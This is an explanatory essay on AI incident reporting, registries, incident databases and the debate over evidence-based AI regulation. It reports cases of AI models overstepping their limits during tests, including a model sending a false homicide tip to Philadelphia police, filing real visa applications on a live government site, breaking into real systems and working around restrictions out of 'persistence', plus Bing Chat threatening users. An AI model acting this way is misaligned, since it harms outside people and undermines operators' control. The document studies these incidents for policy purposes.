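# Incident Reports, Registries and Company Documents as Evidence for AI Policy

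## What counts as an incident record and why policymakers want one

An AI incident record is a written account of an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Journalists, researchers, courts, government agencies and the companies that build the systems all produce them. Policymakers want these records because they want to base regulation on what has gone wrong. But much of the evidence is in the test logs and internal messages of a few companies, and people disagree about whether governments should wait for it before making rules.

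A small case from 2026 shows how such a record comes about. On the night of 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, sent a false murder tip to the police in Philadelphia. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, including one on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect information about open homicide cases. Claude filled in the form as a witness would. Its message began "I may have information regarding this case" and mentioned someone "matching the description", although the page described no suspect.

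The notification email for the tip went to spam. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), neither the police nor Anthropic knew the tip existed until Anthropic found it in its own test logs on 28 September. Anthropic told the police on 7 October and published a report two days later. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then searched the site's records, found the submission labelled as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them.

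### From event to evidence

Before a regulator could use any of this, somebody had to detect the event, write it down, keep the record, pass it on, and be able to compare it with other cases. In Philadelphia, detection nearly failed. From the first night, the police had the message, which read like any vague note from the public, and Anthropic had the log, which nobody there had noticed. Anthropic knew nothing of the tip for the first 72 of the 81 days between its submission and the notice to the police. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". A reporting deadline that started when the company discovered the event could have shortened that delay by nine days at most.

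Searching more thoroughly helps, up to a point. By the end of July 2026, Anthropic had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts (full records of a model's runs) from cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems over the internet, and had found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a fourth break-in, from January. Wanting to disclose quickly, the company had left the searching to an AI agent, which passed over the batch of transcripts containing that case. Staff noticed the batch in August while assembling files for METR, an outside evaluation group. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, Claude reviewed those, and no other case of similar or greater severity turned up. This result is fairly reassuring about serious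 break-ins, but it doesn't limit how many lesser events might remain undiscovered. Anthropic found the Philadelphia tip nineteen days after publishing it.

What people can learn from an incident depends on what the written account includes. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the part of Anthropic's report that covers Claude's instructions. Anthropic had barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying things and sending anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions". Without that clause, a reader would probably assume that Claude had simply disobeyed and miss that some of the fault lies with the people who wrote the task.

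Both traces also survived. The police site still held the message almost twelve weeks later, so the department could check the company's story against its own files. Outsiders cannot do this when the developer has the only copy. US agencies have begun to treat keeping evidence as a discipline of its own. In October 2026 the federal standards institute (NIST) and two security agencies (NSA and CISA) issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the current administration's term for AI. The document sets out ten voluntary practices, one of which is to collect, retain and analyse evidence. The methods are still immature, and two weeks later NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed evidence collection and the sharing of incident information among the areas for future work.

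Anthropic gave different information to the affected agencies, the White House and the public. It notified the agencies whose websites its models had misused and briefed the White House. For the public, it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which names none of the organisations, partly at their own request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The police department identified its own site in a statement, which The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

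Most AI incident records can't be compared with one another because they leave out how much the system was used, which statisticians call the exposure. The false Philadelphia tip, for example, can't be turned into a rate without knowing how many webpages Claude visited in the same exercise. A few records do include the exposure. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise on another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's cyber safeguards were off, so this rate doesn't apply to ordinary use. But another team could repeat the exercise on a newer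 model and compare the rates.

### Incident, near miss, hazard

Comparison also requires people to mean the same thing by "incident", and they do not. The most widely shared definitions come from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set them out on its behalf. An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which harm results, directly or indirectly, from developing or using one or more AI systems, or from a malfunction in them. The harm must be of one of these kinds:

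- injury or harm to people's health, which includes mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violation of human rights, or of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment, which includes financial loss.

The OECD defines an AI hazard the same way as an AI incident, except that the event or circumstance "could plausibly lead" to such harm. A near miss, an event that could have become an incident but did not, therefore counts as a hazard. So does a standing condition, such as a flaw in a system's design or in the setting where it operates.

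Definitions of "incident" vary. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses "incident" for both harmful events and near misses, and "hazard" for a condition of the system that comes before either. The three US agencies define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and thereby breaches limits its operator had set, explicitly or implicitly. Their definition does not require harm or any effect on outsiders, and it excludes cases where an attacker tricked the agent into the act.

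The table applies these definitions to an incident, a near miss and a hazard. The incident, which Wei and Heim cite, is a $25.6 million fraud that criminals carried out with the help of general-purpose AI. The near miss is the Philadelphia tip. The hazard is the fault behind Anthropic's four break-ins, a misconfiguration that connected a supposedly sealed test to the open internet. This example covers only the time before any model had used the connection.

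| Event | Perset and Aranda (OECD) | Wei and Heim | NIST, NSA and CISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted fraud | Incident | Incident (harm event) | Not a control incident: people directed it |
| False tip to police | Hazard (near miss) | Incident (near miss) | Arguably a control incident |
| Test wrongly connected to the internet | Hazard | Issue, not an incident | Probably a control near miss |

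An official counting the incidents among the three events would find one under the OECD's definition, two under Wei and Heim's, and perhaps one under the US agencies', though not the same one as under the OECD's. The US count is uncertain because Claude's instructions had not forbidden using forms, so the tip is a control incident only if an implicit limit covered it and the act was significant enough. The OECD count is also open to argument, because police staff spent time tracing the message and learning of it might well distress a victim's family.

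*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a clearer control incident. In another Anthropic test, the model was supposed to use a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them. On a strict reading of the OECD definition, an incident database would leave this case out.

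Some definitions also require an event to be public. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, compare the wording that different collections use. In the AIAAIC repository, an incident is an event that "becomes public" and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. The Philadelphia tip could not have met that definition before October, regardless of what was in the logs. Agarwal and Nene also find entries in the repository that would not count as incidents under other definitions. For example, they judge that a report of scientific journals publishing papers with AI-written introductions falls outside the OECD's meaning. Two more entries, on companies that trained models on other people's images and videos, might or might not qualify under the earlier OECD wording they quote. In its 2024 text, the OECD partly resolves that question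 by naming intellectual property and stating that developing a system can do harm before anyone deploys it.

### Other places to look

Incident reports are only one source of evidence, and three others need a word of explanation.

A registry is an official list of AI systems or developers, with basic facts about each. An entry for Claude Haiku 4.5 would have given the Philadelphia police a company to call if they had suspected that the tip came from an AI system, but it would have contained nothing about the tip itself. A registry is more useful for establishing which systems exist and who is responsible for them than for recording incidents. Without that information, an official cannot tell whether a developer has reported nothing because nothing happened or because nobody asked.

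Post-deployment monitoring means watching a system once people are using it, through logs, automated filters and users' complaints. It is the most likely way to shorten those 72 days, but monitoring only customers would have missed the run that produced the tip. Although Anthropic was already selling Claude Haiku 4.5, that run was one of the company's own tests.

Legal discovery lets each side in a lawsuit force the other to hand over relevant internal records. It can bring out emails and memos that nobody meant to publish, so it is the best of the three at establishing what a company knew and when. But it begins only after somebody has learned of an event and sued over it.

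### Four uses, and where they conflict

OECD's *Name it to tame it* argues for collecting incident records because policymakers can write better rules if they know the types and frequencies of incidents. People use these records for four different purposes, and a record that is good for one may be poor for another.

An incident report meant to warn others has to come quickly, but it needs little detail. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in tests that the same outside partner had built. Any other developer running that partner's tests would have wanted to hear about the misconfiguration within days, even without a full account of what happened.

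Investigators need the instructions, the logs and details of the setting to find what caused an incident. Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour in its October report to what it calls "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. That seems to fit the visa forms. It fits the false tip less well, since nothing in the published accounts suggests that anything had blocked the task. The two cases may therefore need different remedies.

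Estimating how often something happens takes many records, which can each contain little detail as long as everyone counts the same things and knows the exposure. Insurers need these estimates to set prices, and regulators need them to tell whether a safeguard works. Assigning responsibility takes names, dates and evidence of who knew what. A critic could use the Philadelphia dates alone to make either of two charges against Anthropic, that it failed to watch its own test or that it waited nine days to tell the police.

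The best-known conflict is between learning from incidents and assigning blame for them. A candid report may describe what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that this information is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to an engineer. Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and found few that tried to serve both purposes, because a company that expects a fine has good reason not to volunteer a report.

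Other conflicts get less attention. Anthropic's first search of its transcripts was fast but incomplete, which made it suitable for a warning but not for a count. Its October report withheld details to protect the organisations concerned, but those details would have helped outsiders study the causes. Incident counts are also a poor basis for blame, because under-reporting (the share of real incidents that never reach the record) differs from company to company. A developer that searches 481 million transcripts will have more incidents to report than one that searches none, so ranking developers by their published incidents may punish the most diligent.

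Wei and Heim suggest that governments may have to run separate systems, such as a voluntary channel for companies to share what they have learned and another for citizens to report harm and trigger an audit. The Philadelphia tip could have gone through both, and somebody would then have to decide whether the auditors may read what the company volunteered.

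## The argument for rules that produce evidence

Most ways of collecting incident records need a rule, and people disagree about how much evidence of danger a government should have before making one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". The technology changes fast but evidence about new risks comes slowly, so early rules may prove useless or harmful, while waiting could leave the public unprotected.

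Almost everybody in the dispute claims to want "evidence-based" policy, but they disagree about what a lack of evidence justifies. In the United States, the phrase is not tied to one party. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) note in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* that a 2021 Biden administration memorandum committed federal agencies to evidence-based decisions, and that the Trump administration withdrew it and issued its own order on "gold standard science".

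### The call for evidence-based policy

Much of the current debate goes back to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. It would have required developers of large AI models, and the companies that supply their computing power, to put safeguards in place against catastrophic harm. On 24 September 2024, while the bill awaited Governor Gavin Newsom's decision, seventeen researchers published a short statement, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence for the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard". They warned that significant laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good.

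In their statement, they also asked for much of what their critics want. They thought transparency requirements would make risks easier to analyse and that a registry of capable models might help. They called for continuous monitoring after release and for adverse event reporting, meaning records of how people have misused AI and with what consequences. They proposed a blueprint that would match conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses in advance. People who disagree about which conditions will arise could then agree on how to respond if they did. But they did not say who would have to report or when a government should start, and they listed the right amount of disclosure as a question for further study.

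Newsom vetoed the bill five days later. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) he wrote that a California approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science", a line critics have quoted ever since. His main objection, though, was that the bill chose its targets by the size and cost of a model, not by whether it was used in a risky setting, and so could miss smaller, specialised models that were just as dangerous. He also wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, replied in a press release from California Senate District 11 that some of the leading minds in AI had crafted it, and he rejected any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis.

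Arvind Narayanan, one of the seventeen, and Sayash Kapoor, both of Princeton, object to the numbers behind such bills. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts and using some physics. But human extinction through AI has no similar past events and no trusted model, so forecasters can only guess. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 at 3%, and a quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more. The median among people with a good forecasting record was 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

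Reporting duties can pass the test, even though it sounds like a case against regulation. *AI as Normal Technology*, a longer 2025 essay by the same two writers for the Knight First Amendment Institute, includes adverse event reporting and whistleblower protection among the measures that would help regardless of how AI develops. The writers want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself, and they accept that monitoring may require regulation.

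Newsom's own advisers reached a similar position. In the month of the veto, he asked three academics for a report on governing the technology. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), delivered the following June, counts simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence alongside observed harms. It also recommends "evidence-generating policy", including a system for reporting adverse events, but takes no position on any particular bill.

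Other people use the same phrase to argue for delay. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes several of them. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants to rely on existing regulation until people understand AI's marginal risk, which is the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford research centre, called action on AI discrimination a solution in search of a problem.

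### The reply: biased evidence and two kinds of rule

Casper and his co-authors, who are AI researchers, think the existing evidence is a skewed sample, so a government that responds only to that evidence will neglect whatever it leaves out.

Companies choose what to disclose. After its chatbot Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the technical and managerial choices behind it. Researchers study what they can measure. They can easily train a model to stop making hostile statements about a group of people, but it may keep making subtler associations that are much harder to detect. Many standard tests meant to measure harmlessness instead track a model's general ability. Researchers drawn from a few countries will also look for the prejudices they know. Casper and colleagues give the example of India, where caste and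 religion divide people in ways that Western work on fairness rarely covers.

Another concern is industry funding. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, makes much the same case for general readers. She cites a study of a handful of prestigious universities in which 88% of AI faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or taken funding from them. Casper and colleagues compare this with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which funded efforts to sow doubt and delay regulation. They quote three demands for more evidence without attribution and ask readers to guess who made them: a doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965, Fred Singer opposing climate action in 1990, and a group of members of Congress writing against SB 1047.

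The quiz is clever, but it proves little. By 1965 researchers already had strong evidence that smoking kills, so demanding more was a stalling tactic. Nobody has evidence of that kind for an AI catastrophe. The biases also don't all run in one direction. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people who already fear AI are more likely to take up forecasting its dangers, and Hiscott mentions the cynical theory that companies play up the danger to look like the only people who can manage it. The argument from bias is a good reason to look harder, but it doesn't show how large the danger is.

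Tran and colleagues extracted the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI consultations. In comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, government bodies and civil society organisations cited significantly more research and law. This counts against the related fear that companies control regulators by flooding them with technical material, at least through public comments alone. But citation counts can't show what companies know and leave out, which is what Casper and colleagues worry about most.

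Casper and colleagues also write that five of the seventeen signatories of the 2024 statement had industry ties that it did not disclose: Fei-Fei Li, Joelle Pineau, Gaël Varoquaux, Ion Stoica and Percy Liang. Pineau was vice president of AI research at Meta, and the others had co-founded companies that AI rules might affect. The statement listed only their academic posts. In October 2024 the signatories added a note that several of them had "unlisted affiliations" and that the piece gave their personal views. Casper and colleagues found this inadequate because the note still did not identify the companies. A follow-up article that many of the same people published in July 2025 does give company posts, including Li's and Stoica's. The complaint about disclosure was fair, but it is weaker as an argument against the statement itself, since a registry and reporting duties would fall on those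 same companies.

Casper and colleagues base their reply on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may build or release, and process regulation, which governs how they work, for instance through duties to test, document and report. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring companies to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason, though not always a decisive one, to postpone a substantive rule, but they hold that it is a reason to adopt process rules. A mistaken reporting duty mostly creates needless paperwork, whereas a mistaken ban deprives people of something useful. Reporting duties are also more informative when a government knows little, because it can learn more from each report.

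*Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024), from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, applies this to safety tests. The paper argues that even if today's tests were worthless, that would only be a reason not to make developers pass them. The government could still make developers carry out analyses and report the results, because it needs those results to write better requirements later.

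The two kinds of rule are hard to separate in practice. A duty to obtain an outside risk assessment can delay a release for weeks. SB 1047 is also hard to classify. According to Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, the bill would have forced companies to write their own safety commitments and keep them, without dictating the contents. Writing a commitment is a matter of process. But if a company has promised not to release a dangerous model, a law that holds it to that promise restricts what it may release. It is probably more useful to ask how much harm a given duty would do if it later proved unnecessary.

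### Fifteen objectives, and where seven governments stood

Casper and colleagues list fifteen things a government could do without first deciding which AI risks are real. They fall into four groups:

- A public institute would study risks, evaluate systems and collect good practice.
- Developers would produce nine kinds of document. They would register their most advanced systems, even those they never release, and describe each system's intended uses and scale. They would report on internal and independent risk assessments, their plans to reduce risks, the effects of their systems in use, security, computing resources and shutdown procedures.
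- Outsiders would check the documents. The public would see redacted versions and the authorities full ones, and courts could compare a defendant's documents with those of its peers.
- Three further measures would bring out problems as they happen: labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers and timely reports of substantial incidents.

The paper also compares seven jurisdictions as they stood in February 2025. The comparison is now out of date, but it gives a baseline for the laws that followed.

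| Jurisdiction, February 2025 | In place | Partial or only proposed | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Brazil | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Canada | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| United States | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 14 |

Britain, Canada and the United States each had only one of the measures, a government AI institute. Only the EU required developers to report on their systems in use. The tally lists incident reporting only in the EU and Brazil, and it overstates Brazil's position by counting as law a bill that had passed only the Senate.

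### What a record is worth

The same lack of evidence can count against a strict rule and in favour of a reporting rule. Suppose a strict rule would cost society 10 and fully prevent a loss of 100, and there is an 8% chance that the danger is real. Doing nothing leads to an average loss of 8 (8% of 100), which is less than the cost of the rule, so the government should do nothing given what it knows.

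Suppose it could find out for certain in advance whether the danger is real. It would pass the rule only in the 8% of cases where it is, and the average cost would fall to 8% of 10, or 0.8. Perfect information is therefore worth 7.2.

Real records are worse than that. A record might reveal a real danger only half the time, though it never raises a false alarm. In 4% of cases, the government sees the danger and pays 10 for the rule, which adds 0.4 to the average cost. In another 4%, the danger stays hidden and causes the loss of 100, which adds 4. The average cost is then 4.4, which is 3.6 less than without the record, so a reporting duty that produces the record is worth having if it costs less than 3.6.

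Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody can justify the 8%. The table shows how much depends on that figure by varying it while the rule, loss and record stay the same. The top two probabilities and the fourth are the tournament figures, used only as examples of how widely informed people differ. The loss in the example is not extinction.

| Probability of danger | Best choice without the record | Its average cost | Average cost with the record | Value of the record |
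|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | No rule | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 3% | No rule | 3 | 1.65 | 1.35 |
| 8% | No rule | 8 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| 12% | Strict rule | 10 | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| 30% | Strict rule | 10 | 10 | 0 |

People with any of the first four views could agree on a reporting duty that cost 0.1, although they disagree about the strict rule. The record is worth most to someone at 10%, for whom the decision is evenly balanced.

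Someone who first puts the danger at 30% and then finds nothing in the record will still put it at about 18%, and at that level the strict rule is still the better choice. Since no result could change the decision, the record has no value for making it. This may be why some of the people most afraid of AI are impatient with reporting rules.

Records can be worthless for other reasons. If a report arrives after the harm, or too late for a rule to take effect, the average cost stays at 8 however accurate the report is. False alarms can have the same result. If a record flags half of all real dangers but also 40% of harmless cases, a flag raises the probability of danger only from 8% to 9.8%. That is below the 10% at which the strict rule becomes worthwhile, so a sensible official would ignore the flag. Records also make no difference when an official would refuse to act on any of them, as some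 would.

One remedy for that last problem is to decide on the response in advance. Transformer recommends "if-then commitments", under which a developer or government agrees to have certain protections in place if a model shows a certain dangerous capability. The trigger might be a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on biological weapons. The blueprint that Bommasani and colleagues proposed in 2024 is similar. Under either approach, a record could change a decision, provided that somebody enforced the commitment when the trigger was met.

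### Clean records and rare disasters

The calculation assumed a record that reveals half of all real dangers. For rare disasters, a count of past catastrophes comes nowhere near that.

Suppose developers have released 30 advanced models without a catastrophe, and each release carried the same independent risk, *p*, of causing one. The chance of 30 clean releases is (1 − *p*)³⁰. Statisticians conventionally reject any value of *p* that would give such a record less than a 5% chance. Solving (1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05 gives an upper bound of 9.5%. The rule of three, a shortcut that divides 3 by the number of trials, gives 10%. The clean record is thus compatible with a risk of almost one in ten per release. At that rate, ten more releases would have about a 63% chance of causing at least one catastrophe.

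Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 clean releases, and 0.1% would take about 3,000. Even those figures are too low, because each new model can do things that earlier ones could not, and the safety of an old model is weak evidence about a stronger one. Casper and colleagues point to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine successful missions before it was lost on the tenth. Nine successes rule out only risks above about 28% per flight.

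Thirty clean releases give an upper bound on the risk, not an estimate of it, and are just as compatible with no risk. Track records cannot show that the pessimists are right either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. Telling the two apart by their scores would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring method and a trillion under another. Someone who exaggerates rare risks can therefore keep an excellent record.

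People sometimes foresee a disaster without statistics. The Center for AI Policy cites the geologists who expected Mount St. Helens to erupt in 1980 after more than a century of quiet. Those geologists understood how volcanoes work, but nobody has a comparably reliable theory of how an AI system might escape control. The asteroid example suggests a more modest use for incident records. Small impacts are common enough to count, and physics connects them to large ones. Near misses and control incidents might serve the same purpose for AI, which is a reason to record them as well as disasters. Nobody yet knows, however, whether frequent small failures in AI predict rare large ones.

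### Burden, creep and empty paperwork

Developers may say that fifteen new duties are too many. Casper and colleagues answer that documentation costs far less than restrictions on products, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most demanding duties, such as risk assessments. This is convincing for the largest companies but less so for a small one that has made no such commitment. It is also more convincing for some duties than others, since registering a model might take an afternoon, while an independent risk assessment needs outside experts with access to the system. The paper doesn't estimate the cost of any of the fifteen, so nobody can yet make the comparison that the worked example calls for. Casper and colleagues also defend thresholds of cost or computing power, which Newsom had criticised in SB 1047, as perhaps the only workable proxy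 for risk until governments can evaluate systems well. They concede that a threshold will sometimes give a company more paperwork than regulators intended, but consider that harm negligible.

Others fear that a government that collects documents will later use them to justify bans. Hiscott replies that lawmakers would have to pass new substantive rules before any serious overreach could happen. Casper and colleagues go further and say that if the documents persuade lawmakers to act, the system will have worked, since a democracy should not need protection from information. Both replies address new legislation well but lawsuits less well, because a plaintiff can use a company's own risk assessment against it under existing law. Companies have a real interest in resisting that, even if the public has a stronger interest in the information.

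Casper and colleagues argue that their opponents' 2024 statement invites tokenism, because the four milestones at its end are so vague that a politician could praise them and do nothing. One milestone, a taxonomy of AI risks, arguably existed before the statement came out. Casper and colleagues' own plan is also open to tokenism, since a company can meet a documentation duty with pages of reassuring boilerplate. Their safeguard is outside scrutiny, through publication and through courts that compare different developers' documents. In their February 2025 survey, no jurisdiction had fully adopted the publication measure, and none had given its courts that power.

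## Public databases built from news reports

Few companies publish their own incidents, so most of what outsiders know about these incidents comes from journalists. Three public collections turn news stories into lists of incidents: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. A single entry can be good evidence, but the totals are a poor measure of how dangerous AI is becoming, because they also depend on how much people use AI and how closely reporters cover it.

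### From news story to entry

Sean McGregor, a researcher, began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018, modeling it on aviation's accident records. Anyone can submit a report. Most reports are news articles, though some are court filings, academic papers or social media posts. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), the database had received 5,866 submissions by the middle of 2026, and 123 named people had sent 4,932 of them. Most contributors send in stories they happen to read rather than searching for incidents.

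An editor then decides whether the story describes an incident, which the database defines as "an alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. A near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the damage. It is a near harm when a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a scammer who used a cloned voice, but usually not when a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. The Philadelphia tip would arguably qualify, since a police spam filter stopped it, rather than Claude.

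Editors file every report on the same event under one incident number. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, editors add the regulator's notice to the existing entry. When the same system fails again for much the same reason and causes much the same harm, editors can record the new event as a "variant" of the old one. A coordinated disinformation campaign can have its own entry, with separate entries for its most notable episodes. Matching reports to incidents takes time, and *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that would find the existing incidents most similar to each new report.

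AIAAIC works similarly to the AI Incident Database. Agarwal and Nene submitted a test incident to each and report that anyone can contribute and that both review submissions before publishing them. AIAAIC also accepts "controversies" and records the country and sector of each case. The two databases share only six data fields, so combining them is laborious.

According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor draws on Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then label each group an incident, a hazard or neither. Mengesha and colleagues point out a weakness in the grouping, which uses a rolling four-day window. If a newspaper reports a crash in March, a lawsuit in June and a settlement the next year, the monitor may list three incidents.

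| | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds events | Anyone who submits a report | Anyone who submits a report | Software that scans the news |
| Who decides what counts | Human editors | Human reviewers | Language models |
| Where near misses go | Among incidents | No separate category | Among hazards |
| Size | 1,460 incidents (mid-2026) | 905 incidents (May 2024) | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (mid-2026) |

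The OECD's monitor lists six times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database, but its total includes duplicates and general articles about a type of problem, so the ratio doesn't measure how much more harm it detects. OECD's *Event Registry data* describes a different detection method for the period before November 2024, so any jump in the monitor's count around then may come from the change of method.

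The AI Incident Database held 657 incidents on 5 May 2024. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a total of 1,200 incidents, with 5,300 reports, on 13 October 2025. The database therefore grew by about 380 entries a year, and the pace was much the same up to mid-2026. MIT's *How is AI harming us?* now covers 1,600 incidents. Editors also add old cases, so the number of entries added in a year differs from the number of incidents that happened in it.

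Over the same period, the number of people using AI grew several times faster than the database. One possible explanation is that the editors only have time to add so many incidents. Agarwal and Nene found that, as of May 2024, four named people had submitted about half of all the incidents. Daniel Atherton, who co-wrote the editors' guide, had submitted 149 himself, so the number of incidents recorded in a year might well have fallen if he had taken that year off.

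### How the databases classify harm

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) wrote one of the main schemes for classifying incidents. It separates tangible harm, meaning observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, which usually can't be observed directly. Under another scheme, Goals, Methods, and Failures, annotators record what a system was for, how it worked and which technical fault caused the incident, and mark each answer as known or potential. By September 2024, annotators had applied the CSET scheme to 214 of the roughly 750 incidents in the AI Incident Database, and the other scheme to 188.

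Software now does most of the classification. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to sort incidents into ten types of harm and grade their severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The model stores a short reason for each choice so that people can trace mistakes. It does make mistakes, according to the AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification*.

People don't agree very well on which entries describe a particular harm. Mengesha and colleagues asked raters which entries matched a precise description of a harm, and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Pairs of human raters averaged 0.56 on injuries from driverless cars and 0.68 on harmful chatbot conversations. A language model agreed with the humans slightly better than they agreed with each other, though three or four raters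 per topic are too few to prove much.

### What the editors find hard

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes four recurring problems. One is that many incidents have no clear date. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the system came into use, and the harm had no obvious end, since many of the children went into foster care. Editors also had to decide whether to record one incident or a separate one for each family, and they recorded one. A simple count therefore gives the scandal, which brought down a government, the same weight as a court filing that a lawyer had to correct because AI had invented parts of it.

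A popular product can also fail in the same way thousands of times. A chatbot with millions of users will mislead many of them even if it rarely makes things up, and no editor could write an entry for each case. News reports sometimes group a dozen car crashes together without enough detail to tell them apart.

Some harm is visible only across a whole society. The database has an entry on YouTube's recommendation system, which reportedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. It is hard to say that any one viewer was harmed. Editors include such cases, but Paeth and colleagues consider them perhaps the hardest to compare with others.

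The last problem is missing information. Editors working from news stories seldom know which version of a model was running or how many people it affected. Sometimes nobody knows, because the information was never logged or someone destroyed the logs. Claiming that AI caused a harm also requires judging what would have happened without it, which no one can observe. Paeth and colleagues therefore expect gaps even where the law requires companies to report.

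McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would fill some of the gaps by sharing their own records. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), he writes that, eight years on, this has not happened as he hoped. One obstacle is that companies fear lawsuits, and they have had more reason to since March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction. Governments are used to collecting reports of security flaws, which most people see as a public service, but collecting reports of harm is politically harder because it could expose powerful companies to lawsuits.

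He advises governments to begin with security incidents, and companies to collect incidents privately and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. This could well make products safer, but it would leave the public record as thin as before.

### Why reports can rise while risk falls

The number of reports that reach a database depends on four things:

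**expected reports = exposure × incident rate × chance of detection × chance of reporting**

Exposure is the amount of use, and the incident rate is the number of incidents per use. The chance of reporting here means the probability that an incident somebody has noticed will appear in the database. Suppose that use of a system quadruples in a year while its developer halves the incident rate, and that journalists take more interest, which makes a noticed incident twice as likely to reach the database.

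| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 100 million | 400 million |
| Incidents per million uses | 1 | 0.5 |
| Actual incidents | 100 | 200 |
| Chance of detection | 25% | 25% |
| Chance of reporting, once detected | 20% | 40% |
| Chance of reaching the record | 5% | 10% |
| Expected reports | 5 | 20 |

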